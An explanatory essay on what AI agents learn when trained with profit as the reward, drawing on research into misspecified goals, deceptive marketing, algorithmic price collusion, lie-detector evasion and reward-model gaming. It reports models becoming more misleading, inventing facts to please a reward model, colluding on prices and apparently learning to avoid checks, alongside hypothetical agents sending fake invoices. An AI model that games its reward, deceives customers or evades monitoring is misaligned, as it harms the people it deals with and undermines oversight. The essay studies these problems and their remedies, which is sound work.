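Suppose an agent buys two concert tickets for $50 each the moment they go on sale and resells them for $110 each. It spends $20 on computing, so its profit is $100. Sales records show that two fans bought the tickets, and in a survey the fans say they would have paid up to $130 each. If they were at work when the tickets went on sale and would otherwise have missed the concert, they gained $40 between them. But if they would have bought the same tickets for $50 themselves, the agent cost them $120, and total surplus fell by the $20 spent on computing.

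If the two fans would have missed the concert, somebody else lost a chance to go. If two other people would have bought the tickets for $50 each and valued them at $90 each, they lost $80 between them. Total surplus then rose by $60, because the tickets went to people who wanted them more. If those two people also valued the tickets at $130 each, they lost $160 and total surplus fell by $20. The concert venue could find out which is more likely by blocking agents from a random half of its concerts and asking everyone who tried to buy a ticket what it was worth to them.

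The reseller probably wasn't the only agent trying to buy those tickets. If four others each spent $20 on computing and got none, their $80 in spending would turn the $60 gain in total surplus into a $20 loss.

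## What does a model learn when profit is its reward?

The agent that resold two concert tickets made $100 whether total surplus rose by $60 or fell by $20. If its developer then trained it with profit as the reward, both outcomes would reinforce reselling equally.

The agents in Vending-Bench 2 and in the trials with real businesses were told to make money but not trained to, so the models themselves didn't change. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, so what the model learns can carry over to later jobs, including ones where nobody mentions profit.

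### How the reward works

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times from the same starting point. A program adds up the money from each attempt and compares it with the others:

advantage = (money from this attempt − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how spread out the results are. Training adjusts the weights to make the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the steps in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The model then makes a new set of attempts.

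Training works without anyone identifying which step earned the money. If the most profitable attempt included a lie to a supplier, a good choice of drinks and a friendly note to a customer, all three become more likely. Over many attempts, the effect on habits that don't change earnings roughly averages out, but lying becomes increasingly likely if it reliably lowers the supplier's price.

If one model made four attempts that turned out like agent A's repair, B's business stealing, C's early trade and D's fake invoice, each would earn $100. Each would therefore have an advantage of zero, and the model would remain equally likely to do any of them. The attempts would change total surplus by +$250, $0, −$10 and −$25 respectively, but the reward includes only the agent's own profit.

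Now suppose the repair customer bargains the price down by $10 and the invoice brings in $10 more. The repair still adds $250 and the invoice still destroys $25. But the repair's advantage becomes −1.4 and the invoice's becomes +1.4, so the model becomes less likely to repair software and more likely to send fake invoices. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the push would be just as strong if the gaps between the four results were a thousand times larger.

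Taking money is also well rewarded in training wherever it is easier than making something. If one in five searches for a repair client succeeds, and searching costs nothing, repairs earn an average of $20 per attempt and add $50 to total surplus. If one in four recipients pays a fake invoice, invoices earn an average of $21.25 and lower total surplus by $10. A model trained on these results would shift towards sending fake invoices.

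Rewarding profit can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes. A model that never sends fake invoices is never rewarded for them, so a model that starts out honest may stay honest even where fraud would be profitable. But a trick that appears once in a thousand attempts can become common if it is profitable enough.

### Goals that leave things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem mathematically. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of them. If the machine's search for improvements settles, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its minimum, because until then the machine can always gain by taking more resources from it.

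Their main theorem is that, for any level of wellbeing, however low, pursuing the incomplete goal far enough leaves the person at or below that level, provided that an attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that the person always prefers more of each attribute, that increasing any attribute uses up more of the limited resources, and that the machine pursues one fixed goal as far as it can. It also assumes, roughly, that a world pushed too far in any direction is either impossible or bad.

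Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the wellbeing of the community, and total value is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, the total is 16. If the system pursues only revenue and engagement, the total can rise at first, reaching 20 when all four scores equal 5, but then it falls. If no score can go below zero, the total ends at about 14, with revenue and engagement at about 7 each and the other two at zero.

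A profit reward could likewise do some good before it does harm. An unskilled shopkeeper that learns to stock what people want increases both its own profit and its customers' gains. The theorem describes what happens once no such improvements remain.

Its condition about how large losses can get also fits some people better than others. A customer who can walk away won't knowingly accept a deal that leaves them worse off, which limits their loss. Fraud victims, misled customers and bystanders don't have that protection.

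Money causes a further problem as a reward because people usually want it for what it can buy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a reward can go badly wrong if it gives even a little credit for an intermediate step towards the real goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward but is followed by a very long wait, while staying at the intermediate step repeatedly earns a twentieth as much. If the goal pays $100 every hundred days and the intermediate step pays $5 a day, the agent earns the most by never reaching the goal. An agent whose reward counts customers' deposits as they arrive could similarly learn to collect deposits and put off the work.

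### Training models to please an audience

Experimental evidence suggests that commercial rewards can make language models less honest, although the most direct test didn't use profit as the reward. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For sales, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products, and GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose between them. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the winning pitch and the reasoning behind it. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

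The results below are for the second version, tested on new products, candidates and news stories. GPT-4o judged how often the messages contained false or misleading claims, and people checked its accuracy.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
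| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Dishonesty usually rose, even though the models had instructions to stick to the truth. But Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more often. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also rose. Most of the changes were small in absolute terms. For example, about three more of every thousand sales pitches by Llama were misleading.

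The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers, so the extra false claims don't necessarily explain the gains in persuasion. Those gains do seem real, at least for Llama. People shown pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases.

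The reward in this experiment was approval from simulated customers, who paid nothing, received no product and couldn't ask for a refund. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. If the case had arrived in hard plastic, a real seller might have had to take it back, and the cost would have lowered a reward based on profit. But a lie that customers never discovered would raise either kind of reward.

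### Training on bargains and business results

A negotiator's share of the gains from a deal is closer to profit. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models to haggle over consumer goods, partly by rewarding them for this share.

The models first learned to imitate a stronger model's negotiations. This roughly doubled their share of the gains in most cases, but they often closed fewer deals. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 49% of the deals that could have benefited both sides, down from 97%. In the second stage, the model attempted each negotiation eight times and was rewarded for its share of the gains, for following the format and for bargaining consistently. Its deal rate recovered to 99%, while its share of the gains fell to 40%, almost exactly its level before any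 training.

The reward counted only the model's own share of the gains, but it led to more deals worth making. That share counted as zero if the model walked away, so it could earn more by agreeing than by holding out.

The reward was also a flawed measure of profit, because it scored a sale at a loss the same as no sale. When no price could suit both sides, the smaller model sold to GPT-4.1 at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations after the first stage and 4% after the second. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as a pilot study, with only one opponent during the reward stage.

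Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, trained a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the results of a simulated business. The model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler that sells to passing shoppers and to six regular customers, such as restaurants. In the harder versions, regular customers who don't get everything they ordered buy less in the following weeks. If deliveries fall 10% short for three weeks, the business loses two-thirds of these customers' orders. The model can avoid this by buying emergency stock nearby, at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

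For training, the researchers restored the simulation to a morning late in a 90-day quarter and let the model finish the quarter four times. An attempt scored 1 if it made more profit than an earlier run by another model from the same morning, and 0 otherwise. After just 64 attempts, they tested the model on a business it hadn't seen. It withdrew protection from customers an average of once per quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model. It lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters, compared with three of 12 for the untrained model. The average result improved by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the improvement could easily be chance. The business still lost about $4,500 a quarter.

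The trained model treated customers more reliably, although its reward counted only the wholesaler's profit. This is encouraging, but in the simulation, neglecting customers reduced profit within weeks. The simulation's accounts also subtracted an estimate of the orders that lost customers would have placed in the 28 days after the quarter ended. Without that deduction, the model could have neglected customers in the last few weeks with little effect on profit.

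The team also tried using dollars directly as the reward, which worked worse. The simulation scored a crash as a loss of $65,000. If three attempts lose $5,000 each and a fourth crashes, the average is −$20,000, so the three losing attempts each score $15,000 above average and the model learns to repeat them. Over four rounds of training, the share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% under the simpler scoring.

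### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The clearest evidence that a pure profit reward can teach capture comes from much simpler programs. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating how much each price will earn in each situation. The situation here is the prices that the sellers charged recently. After every round, the program updates one entry:

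new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts. If α is 0.1, the old estimate is $100, this round's profit is $20 and the last term is $90, then the estimate for that price rises slightly, to $101. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random.

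Calvano and colleagues let such programs compete in simulated markets, running 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. Two competing programs typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. With three or four sellers, prices were lower but still substantially above the competitive level.

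A rival's retaliation can make a price cut unprofitable. When two agents both sold cans at $3, each earned $40 a day, and an agent that cut its price earned $75 that day. If the rival responds with three days of low prices, during which each earns $10 a day, the agent that cut its price earns $105 over the four days instead of the $160 it would have earned at $3. The formula doesn't include what customers lose from the high price.

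What a model learns depends on its algorithm as well as its reward. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most such experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is widely used in real pricing. The paper also cites work in which enough random experimentation prevents collusion. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), programs that also calculate what they would have earned at other prices tend to price competitively.

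The programs in the 2020 study also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, which is far too slow for a shop that changes its prices once a day. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive pricing much faster, though only in some runs.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites some real-market evidence from German petrol stations. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had simply predicted demand better, a station should have been able to benefit even if its rival didn't use it. But this doesn't show that the programs learned to collude by trial and error, since their designers could have built in a cautious response to rivals.

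### Traders that learn to hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) gave Q-learning programs private information about an asset's value and let them trade on it repeatedly. A program that trades heavily on good news pushes up the price and reveals its information. If all the programs trade lightly, the price moves less and they earn more in total, although each has an incentive to trade more than the others.

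The programs learned to hold back in two ways. The first arose when prices clearly reflected what the informed traders had done. A sharp price movement then led all the programs to trade heavily for a while, a response similar to the punishments in the pricing experiment. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

When random trading by others made prices harder to interpret, the programs mistakenly traded cautiously, which the three economists call "artificial stupidity". Imagine that a bold trade earns $40 or loses $16 with equal probability, for an average of $12, while a cautious trade always earns $8. A program that has bad luck with bold trades lowers its estimate of them, switches to cautious ones and rarely tries bold ones again. A program that has good luck keeps making bold trades until it has a bad run too. A program would earn less if it alone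 made this mistake, but they all earn more when they all make it.

In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues found that the programs' extra profit comes mainly from investors who don't react to news when the programs punish each other. When the programs hold back by mistake, it comes mainly from people who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. In both cases, prices contain less information and trading becomes more expensive, so the programs earn more by providing less of the two services that traders cite to defend their profits.

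Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion when the programs have no agreement or intent. That is a reasonable objection to the word, and it matters in court, but it doesn't change who gains and who loses.

### What makes cheating unprofitable

There is a good case for using profit as a reward. Profit is harder to fake than a grader's approval because buyers spending their own money have a reason to check what they are getting. A programming agent might persuade an evaluator that a repair works, but a client whose software still crashes may refuse to pay. Profit also subtracts costs, so rewarding it discourages wasted computing and unwanted stock, which a reward for pleasing customers might not.

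Repeat customers can make honesty profitable if the model's reward covers a long enough period. If overcharging a customer brings in $30 today but loses $10 of profit in each later month, the seller gains $10 over two months but loses $30 over six. A model rewarded for profit over two months would learn to overcharge. Tourists, bereaved families and other people who buy only once have no later purchases to withhold, although their reviews may reduce the seller's other sales.

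The agent also has to connect the penalty with what it did. Before training their own model, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes tested nine leading models in 323 simulated quarters where badly served customers ordered less. The models wrote down the link between falling orders and their own short deliveries in only 21% of these quarters. In 4%, they noted the link and protected every customer within three days. Grok 4.7 noted it in 26 quarters but never protected every customer within three days. Training may improve on this, but a penalty that arrives weeks later among many other events is a weak signal.

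The law can make fraud unprofitable too. If a fake invoice earns $100 and carries a 10% chance of a $2,000 fine, it loses $100 on average. But a real fine may arrive years after training ends, and a simulation includes fines only if someone programs them in. Some profitable harm is legal. Breaking competition law generally requires an agreement between firms, so high prices set by algorithms that never communicate are generally lawful, as *Learning to Charge More* notes.

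### An agent that shortchanges its owner

Market prices can also restrain an agent, according to Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In this economic model, firms give computing capacity to agents, which divide it between productive work and a task the owner didn't authorise, such as gaming a performance test. Each agent maximises

expected share of profit that survives × firm's profit + score from the unauthorised task

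When agents throughout the economy divert capacity from productive work, firms have less use for human workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining productive AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. With Pinter's illustrative numbers, halving productive capacity across the economy raises the value of an additional unit by 74%. Scarcity alone would raise it by 59% if wages stayed the same, so falling wages provide only part of the restraint on diversion.

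This restraint can fail if diverting capacity also makes a disaster more likely. Pinter assumes that a disaster destroys firms' income but not the agent's score on the test, so agents have less reason to do productive work as the risk of disaster rises. The same illustration then has three possible outcomes, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of their capacity. Firms can expect to keep roughly 86% of their income in the first outcome but only about 2% in the last, where an agent gives up almost nothing by working on its score. Pinter also asked leading language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with little diversion. These answers are a weak basis for a forecast, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory.

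The model is about agents that care too little about their owner's profit, and its firms can profit only by producing something. An agent trained on profit might instead care too much about it. When agent D sends its fake invoice, it diverts nothing from its owner, who receives the full $100, and lower wages wouldn't help the stranger who paid.

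## Can a profit reward be corrected?

When agent D's fake invoice earns $100, the $125 that the victim loses doesn't enter the reward. The simplest correction is to subtract it. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, does this for pollution and similar harms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) defines it as a charge on each unit of an activity, equal to the cost that one more unit imposes on others. In training, nobody has to collect the money, because the developer can write the charge into the reward:

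reward = profit − estimated losses to others

D's reward falls from $100 to −$25. If the charge covers every loss, C's reward falls to −$10 and B's to zero. An ordinary Pigouvian tax covers only harm that prices leave out, so B, which took a client from a rival, would keep its $100, and C probably would too.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a charge set too low leaves part of the harm unpriced. Suppose the developer puts the victim's loss at $60, so the invoice still scores $40. Training compares attempts with each other, so the invoice becomes less likely if it is compared with a repair that earns $100, but more likely if it is compared with three failed searches for a client, which earn nothing. A charge that is too low is therefore least effective where honest work is hard to find.

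*The AI Layoff Trap* offers more support for rough charges. In its model, firms automate too much, and the loss grows with the square of the gap between private and social cost, so a tax that closes half the gap removes three-quarters of the loss. But those firms can respond by automating slightly less. An agent deciding whether to send an invoice has no middle option, so a partial charge may not change its decision.

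Agents can also learn to avoid the charge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the AI Economist, a simulation in which one program learns to set taxes while others learn to work under them. The most skilled workers learned to shift income between periods to pay less tax. An agent that pays for measured harm could similarly shift the harm to people whose losses nobody measures.

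Tests of charges for harm have used much simpler programs than language models. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a program that can reach its goal faster by polluting learns to behave inefficiently unless someone pays it not to. *LLM Economist* (2025) uses language models, but they face income taxes rather than charges for harm, and their weights never change. No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on profit minus the harm the model does to others.

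Even an accurate charge doesn't account for the benefits an agent gives away. A's reward stays at $100, although its repair adds $250 of value. An agent would still build the less valuable of two tools if it earned more from that tool.

### Paying an agent what it adds

Full appropriation, where a party earns its whole marginal contribution, would solve that problem. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, developed in the 1960s and 1970s, uses payments to achieve this.

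Suppose three agents want the same hour of chip time, which is worth $10, $7 and $4 to them. Each reports a value, and the agent with the highest report gets the hour. The winner pays the value that the others lose because it took part. Without the $10 agent, the $7 agent would have had the hour, so the winner pays $7 and keeps $3. This $3 is its marginal contribution, because its presence raises the value of the hour from $7 to $10.

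Lying doesn't help, because an agent's report affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If the $7 agent reported $11, it would win and pay $10 for something it values at $7. Agents can still collude. If the $10 agent pays the $7 agent $1 to stay away, the price falls to $4.

The rule can also require paying out more money than the market collects. A and its customer each have a marginal contribution of $250. The repair costs $50 and is worth $300, so for both of them to gain $250, the customer must pay only $50 while A receives $300. Somebody else has to supply the missing $250.

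A training reward avoids this expense because it is a number in a program, not a payment. The developer can credit A with $250 while the customer pays the usual $150. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) write that a designer who sets the agents' goals doesn't need auctions to get honest reports from them. But the developer doesn't set customers' goals, and still has to find out that the repair was worth $300.

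The version of this idea for learning agents is the difference reward:

difference reward = total surplus with the agent − total surplus without it

| Agent | Profit | Profit minus all losses to others | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repairs software | $100 | $100 | $250 |
| B: wins a client from a rival | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| C: trades ahead of news | $100 | −$10 | −$10 |
| D: sends a fake invoice | $100 | −$25 | −$25 |

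*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) proves that an agent's actions always move this reward and the total in the same direction. The agent can't change what the total would be if the agent were absent, so anything that raises its reward by $1 must raise the total by $1.

B's reward of zero only removes the incentive to chase the client. It doesn't teach a model to work badly, because if B took the client and botched the job, the client would lose what the rival would have delivered, and B's reward would be negative. If the rival closed down, B's contribution would rise to as much as $250. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) argues that an agent's contribution depends on which other agents are present.

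Wolpert and Tumer illustrate the problem with six drivers split equally between two routes, each losing 83 points in time or tolls. A new road then links the routes. The first driver to use it loses only 81 points, but adds so much traffic to one busy stretch that the other five together lose 28 more. More drivers follow, until all six lose 92 each. Under a difference reward, switching would have lowered the first driver's reward by 26 points, so the driver would have stayed on the old route.

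Wolpert and Tumer tested difference rewards on simulated computer networks in which learning programs routed data. When each router chose the lowest-cost path for its own traffic, costs were up to 32% higher than with difference rewards. The difference rewards relied on an estimate of which traffic each router affected, which Wolpert and Tumer describe as "clearly rather poor". *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) also reports that difference rewards did much better than a natural version of charging for externalities. These results are good evidence that a rough estimate of an agent's influence can be enough for difference rewards to work. However, a computer could add up everyone's costs exactly in those networks, and nobody can do that in a market.

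In a simulation, the developer doesn't need to estimate what would have happened without the agent. That outcome is the same for all attempts that start from the same point, so it cancels out when the training formula subtracts the group's average. The developer needs only the total surplus from each attempt. Developers can't rerun a real market, so they have to estimate this outcome. If the developer wrongly assumes that B's rival would have turned the client down, B's reward could jump from zero to $250. An agent could also exploit the choice of starting point. If it causes a fault on Monday and repairs it on Tuesday, a comparison that starts on Tuesday credits it with a valuable repair.

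Other people's gains are just as hard to measure. If the developer asks customers what a repair was worth, an agent can raise its reward by persuading them to give a higher figure. A profit reward gives it less reason to do this, because the agent benefits only if the customer pays more.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) show how readily models exploit an imperfect estimate. They trained small language models to score well on a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is, and checked the answers with two larger, more accurate reward models. By the larger models' standards, between 41% and 66% of the improvement in predicted quality was unearned. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and the models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from a range of 83% to 95%. Another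 gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and the models trained on it left 67% to 98% of factual questions unanswered, often explaining how to look up the answer instead. On average, true quality levelled off rather than collapsing.

Researchers have trained language models by rewarding their marginal contributions, but only to a team's shared task. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses these rewards to prevent one model from contributing little while another does the work, and notes that the obvious way of estimating marginal contributions takes too much computation for long texts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that crediting individual messages takes more computation as their number grows. No published experiment seems to have rewarded a language model for its contribution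 to customers, rivals and strangers as well.

### Penalties and what they teach

A developer who can't measure everyone's gains can keep profit as the reward and penalise particular kinds of conduct, such as false statements, collusion and refused refunds. This needs much less information. For example, a rule against billing people who ordered nothing would stop D without an estimate of the victim's loss. But B and C would keep their $100 because they broke no rule.

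Each rule still needs a way to detect violations. Refused refunds are easy to find in an agent's emails, but a penalty for every refusal would teach the agent to pay refunds it doesn't owe. A checker can compare a quoted price with the agent's records, as Andon Labs did, but it can't easily tell whether the agent meant to keep a promise.

Collusion is harder to detect. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained a small language model to set prices against different rivals. The version trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high, while the version trained against a rival that kept undercutting it learned to match the cuts. When Tran and Yu paired each version with a copy of itself, both pairs could earn nearly monopoly profits.

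To test whether anyone was enforcing those prices, Tran and Yu copied the market, forced one seller to cut its price by 10%, and watched how the other responded. The model that had faced the copycat ignored the cut. The model that had faced the undercutter matched it in full, but this amounted to enforcing the cartel in only four of nine training runs. A penalty for retaliating would miss the pair with the copycat, even though its customers pay just as much. A penalty for high prices would catch both pairs, but it could also hit a seller with high costs or a better product.

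Training that penalises only detected misconduct rewards misconduct that goes undetected. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. They scored truthful answers 1, detected lies −1 and undetected lies 2. They trained a reward model to predict these scores, then used its predictions to train a language model.

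Suppose the detector catches 60% of lies. A lie picked at random then scores 0.2 on average, less than the 1 point for telling the truth, but a model that learns which lies get through scores 2 every time. In the experiment, when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. When the detector caught 95%, 8% of the answers were deceptive.

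Two other training choices kept models more honest. One was a penalty for drifting too far from an honest starting model. The other was training on fixed pairs of answers instead of the model's own attempts, which gave the model little chance to discover what the detector missed. With realistic detectors, training on fixed pairs kept deception below 25%. That method would be hard to use for an agent learning to make money, because such an agent usually has to try things for itself.

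How often a developer checks also matters, even when the average penalty stays the same. Wang and colleagues replaced the reward for some answers with a more accurate score and penalized the unearned part of the original reward. They made the penalty larger when checks were rarer, so that the chance of a check times the size of the penalty stayed constant. In the same way, a 2% chance of a $5,000 fine should deter an owner who cares only about average profit as much as a 20% chance of a $500 one. But judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 71.4% of the time when 20% of answers were checked and only 67.2% when 2% were, barely above the 66.6% with no checks. Rare, very large penalties let a few answers dominate each training update, which probably explains part of the difference.

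Wang and colleagues also tried checking only suspicious answers. Slightly more answers than expected then scored just below the threshold for a check, so the model may have been learning to avoid checks. This was an excess of 3.7%, and the difference from the result with random checks could be due to chance. Random checks worked about as well per check, and they have no threshold that the model could learn to stay under.

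These experiments penalised lies and unearned scores, not misconduct that brought in money. No one has yet tested whether penalties would work as well on a model trained on profit.

### Which tasks to train on

Another approach is to keep the profit reward unchanged and use it only where profit is already close to the value created. It would suit software repairs for informed clients who return if they are satisfied, but not trading against amateurs on a prediction market, where most of the gain comes from the amateurs' losses.

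Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, show how a developer could check whether a task rewards taking value from others. They trained models to sell in simulated contract negotiations, rewarding each only for its own result, and also measured the buyers' results. With the two largest models, buyers lost 88% and 93% as much as the sellers gained, so training mostly moved value from buyers to sellers. This measure resembles Kurlat's ratio, but the scores aren't in dollars, so adding them assumes that a point is worth the same to each side.

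When Tabacof and Joglekar tripled the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, and kept the negotiations the same, buyers lost only about half as much as sellers gained, and the two sides' combined result improved. A developer therefore can't rely on approving a task once, because the share of the gain that comes from other people also depends on how the model is trained.

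The rivals a model trains against also affect the prices it learns to set. Before training, Tran and Yu's model set prices far above a monopolist's. Training against copies of itself lowered them to about the competitive level, while training against the copycat lowered them only to near the monopoly level. The reward in both cases was the model's own profit. However, the model trained against copies of itself had learned to use a fixed markup regardless of its rivals, so it might do badly in a market with different costs or customers.

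Rewarding useful work can also encourage unnecessary work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, cite a car repair shop that paid mechanics for each completed repair, which led them to mislead customers about what needed fixing. The shop could easily count repairs but couldn't judge the mechanics' diagnoses. An AI agent rewarded for accepted repairs may likewise find faults that don't matter. A buyer therefore needs to know whether the work was necessary, as well as whether it was done properly.

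In such cases, economists usually advise weakening the incentive for whatever is easy to measure. A school might pay teachers a fixed salary so that they don't spend all their time preparing pupils for tests. A developer could similarly give profit less weight and accept slower progress at making money.

The main drawback of excluding tasks from training is that agents will meet them anyway. A model that has never trained on haggling may haggle badly for its owner, or pick up tricks from other training. No published study seems to have compared a model trained on carefully chosen profitable tasks with one trained on all profitable tasks.

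### What the law fills in

A developer could also train on profit and leave the rest to the courts, as society largely does with companies. An economic argument supports training on profit. If an owner can't tell whether an agent is making good decisions, the owner can sell it the business for a fixed sum. The agent then keeps all the profit, so it gains from every improvement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers could do something similar by rewarding an AI system for a company's wider results as well as its narrow task.

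Those results can reflect values that nobody wrote into the task. When Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas, the offence probably damaged the company's relationships with users, advertisers and staff. A system rewarded for maintaining those relationships would have had a reason to avoid the mistake. But profit reflects people's anger only if they can cost the company money, and D's victim may be unable to do so because they may never find out who sent the invoice.

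Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly argue that no contract or reward can list everything that might happen. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because, if it broke, courts would read a duty of care into the contract, other employers might hear about it, and the worker would feel bad. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries knocks the vase over.

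Liability therefore can't correct an agent the way it corrects a person. A court fines the owner, and the model stays the same until somebody retrains it. But liability can give the owner a reason to pay for better training and checks. That works if victims notice the harm, can prove who caused it and lose enough to make a claim worthwhile. Nobody will sue, for example, over unwanted emails that cost each recipient about 8 cents of time.

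Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to find out what a community expects, as the worker does, instead of following a fixed list of values. The right action depends on the situation. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, for example, nobody would mind a broken vase. This research proposal has not been tested, and a model that predicts a court's judgment could be as easy to exploit as Wang and colleagues' reward models.

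Agents can also respond to penalties without training if someone tells them about the penalties while they work. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models run competing firms that each made two products. With no intervention, the firms often divided the products between them, and 50% of runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban on collusion made no reliable difference. In a third version, a program monitored the market, warned firms and fined repeat offenders up to all of a round's profit, and severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

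This large effect suggests that enforcement matters more than the wording of a rule. But the program looked for some of the same patterns the researchers used to score collusion, mainly how far the firms had divided up the products. If two firms had both cut production of everything, they would also have raised prices, and the score might not have shown it.

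## What does GDP record when an AI agent earns money?

To reward an agent for total surplus, someone has to estimate what customers, rivals and strangers gained or lost. Gross domestic product (GDP), which governments already publish and forecasters often use to judge how much value AI creates, measures an economy's production rather than total surplus. For a single agent, the two can differ greatly.

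### Which income counts

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates GDP for the United States. BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) explains that total spending by final users should equal the total value added by all producers.

A tyre that a driver buys is a final purchase, so it adds to GDP. If a car maker buys the tyre instead, it is an intermediate purchase and isn't counted separately, because the price of the finished car already includes it. Equipment that a firm buys to use for more than a year counts as investment, which is a final purchase.

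GDP leaves out holding gains, which come from changes in the price of things people already own. It also leaves out theft. The IMF's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter of the international manual, defines a transaction as an interaction by mutual agreement. This excludes burglary but includes taxes, because the community as a whole accepts them.

Illegal sales to willing buyers count toward GDP in principle. The older European rules in *Borderline cases* treat even sales of stolen property as transactions. An agent that resold stolen laptops would therefore provide a resale service that belongs in GDP, although the thief who supplied them produced nothing. In practice, BEA omits illegal businesses from US GDP because it has no data on them.

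### The four agents in the national accounts

If a household pays agent A $150 to repair its software, GDP records $150. A's value added is $100, and the other $50 is the value added of the companies that supply A's computing power and testing. Total GDP may rise by less than $150, because that computing power could have produced something else. The household would have paid up to $300, but GDP doesn't record its $150 gain.

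If a firm pays for the repair, its value added falls by the same $150 that A and its suppliers add, so GDP rises only if the firm sells more. If the repair fixes a checkout page and brings in $300 of extra sales at no other cost, GDP rises by $300, the full value of the repair. If the repair only saves salaried staff an afternoon of frustration, GDP doesn't change. If A instead writes the firm a new program that will last for years, the purchase counts as investment and adds $150 to GDP immediately.

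Agent B does a job that a rival would have done at the same price and cost, so GDP stays the same unless the rival is in another country. GDP covers production inside a country's borders, so a US agent that takes a client from an equally good Canadian agent can raise US GDP by up to $150 without creating any value.

Agent C's $110 is a holding gain, so GDP excludes it. Whether the $10 that C spent on early news adds to GDP depends on who owns C. If a trading firm owns C, the purchase is intermediate consumption and adds nothing overall. If C invests one person's savings, the $10 may count as household spending and raise GDP by $10.

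Suppose a fund runs C for a group of savers and charges them $20. The fee pays for a service, investment management, so GDP rises by $20 even though the trade lowered total surplus by $10. If the fund charges $50 instead, GDP rises by $50, although the only other difference is that the savers keep less of the gain.

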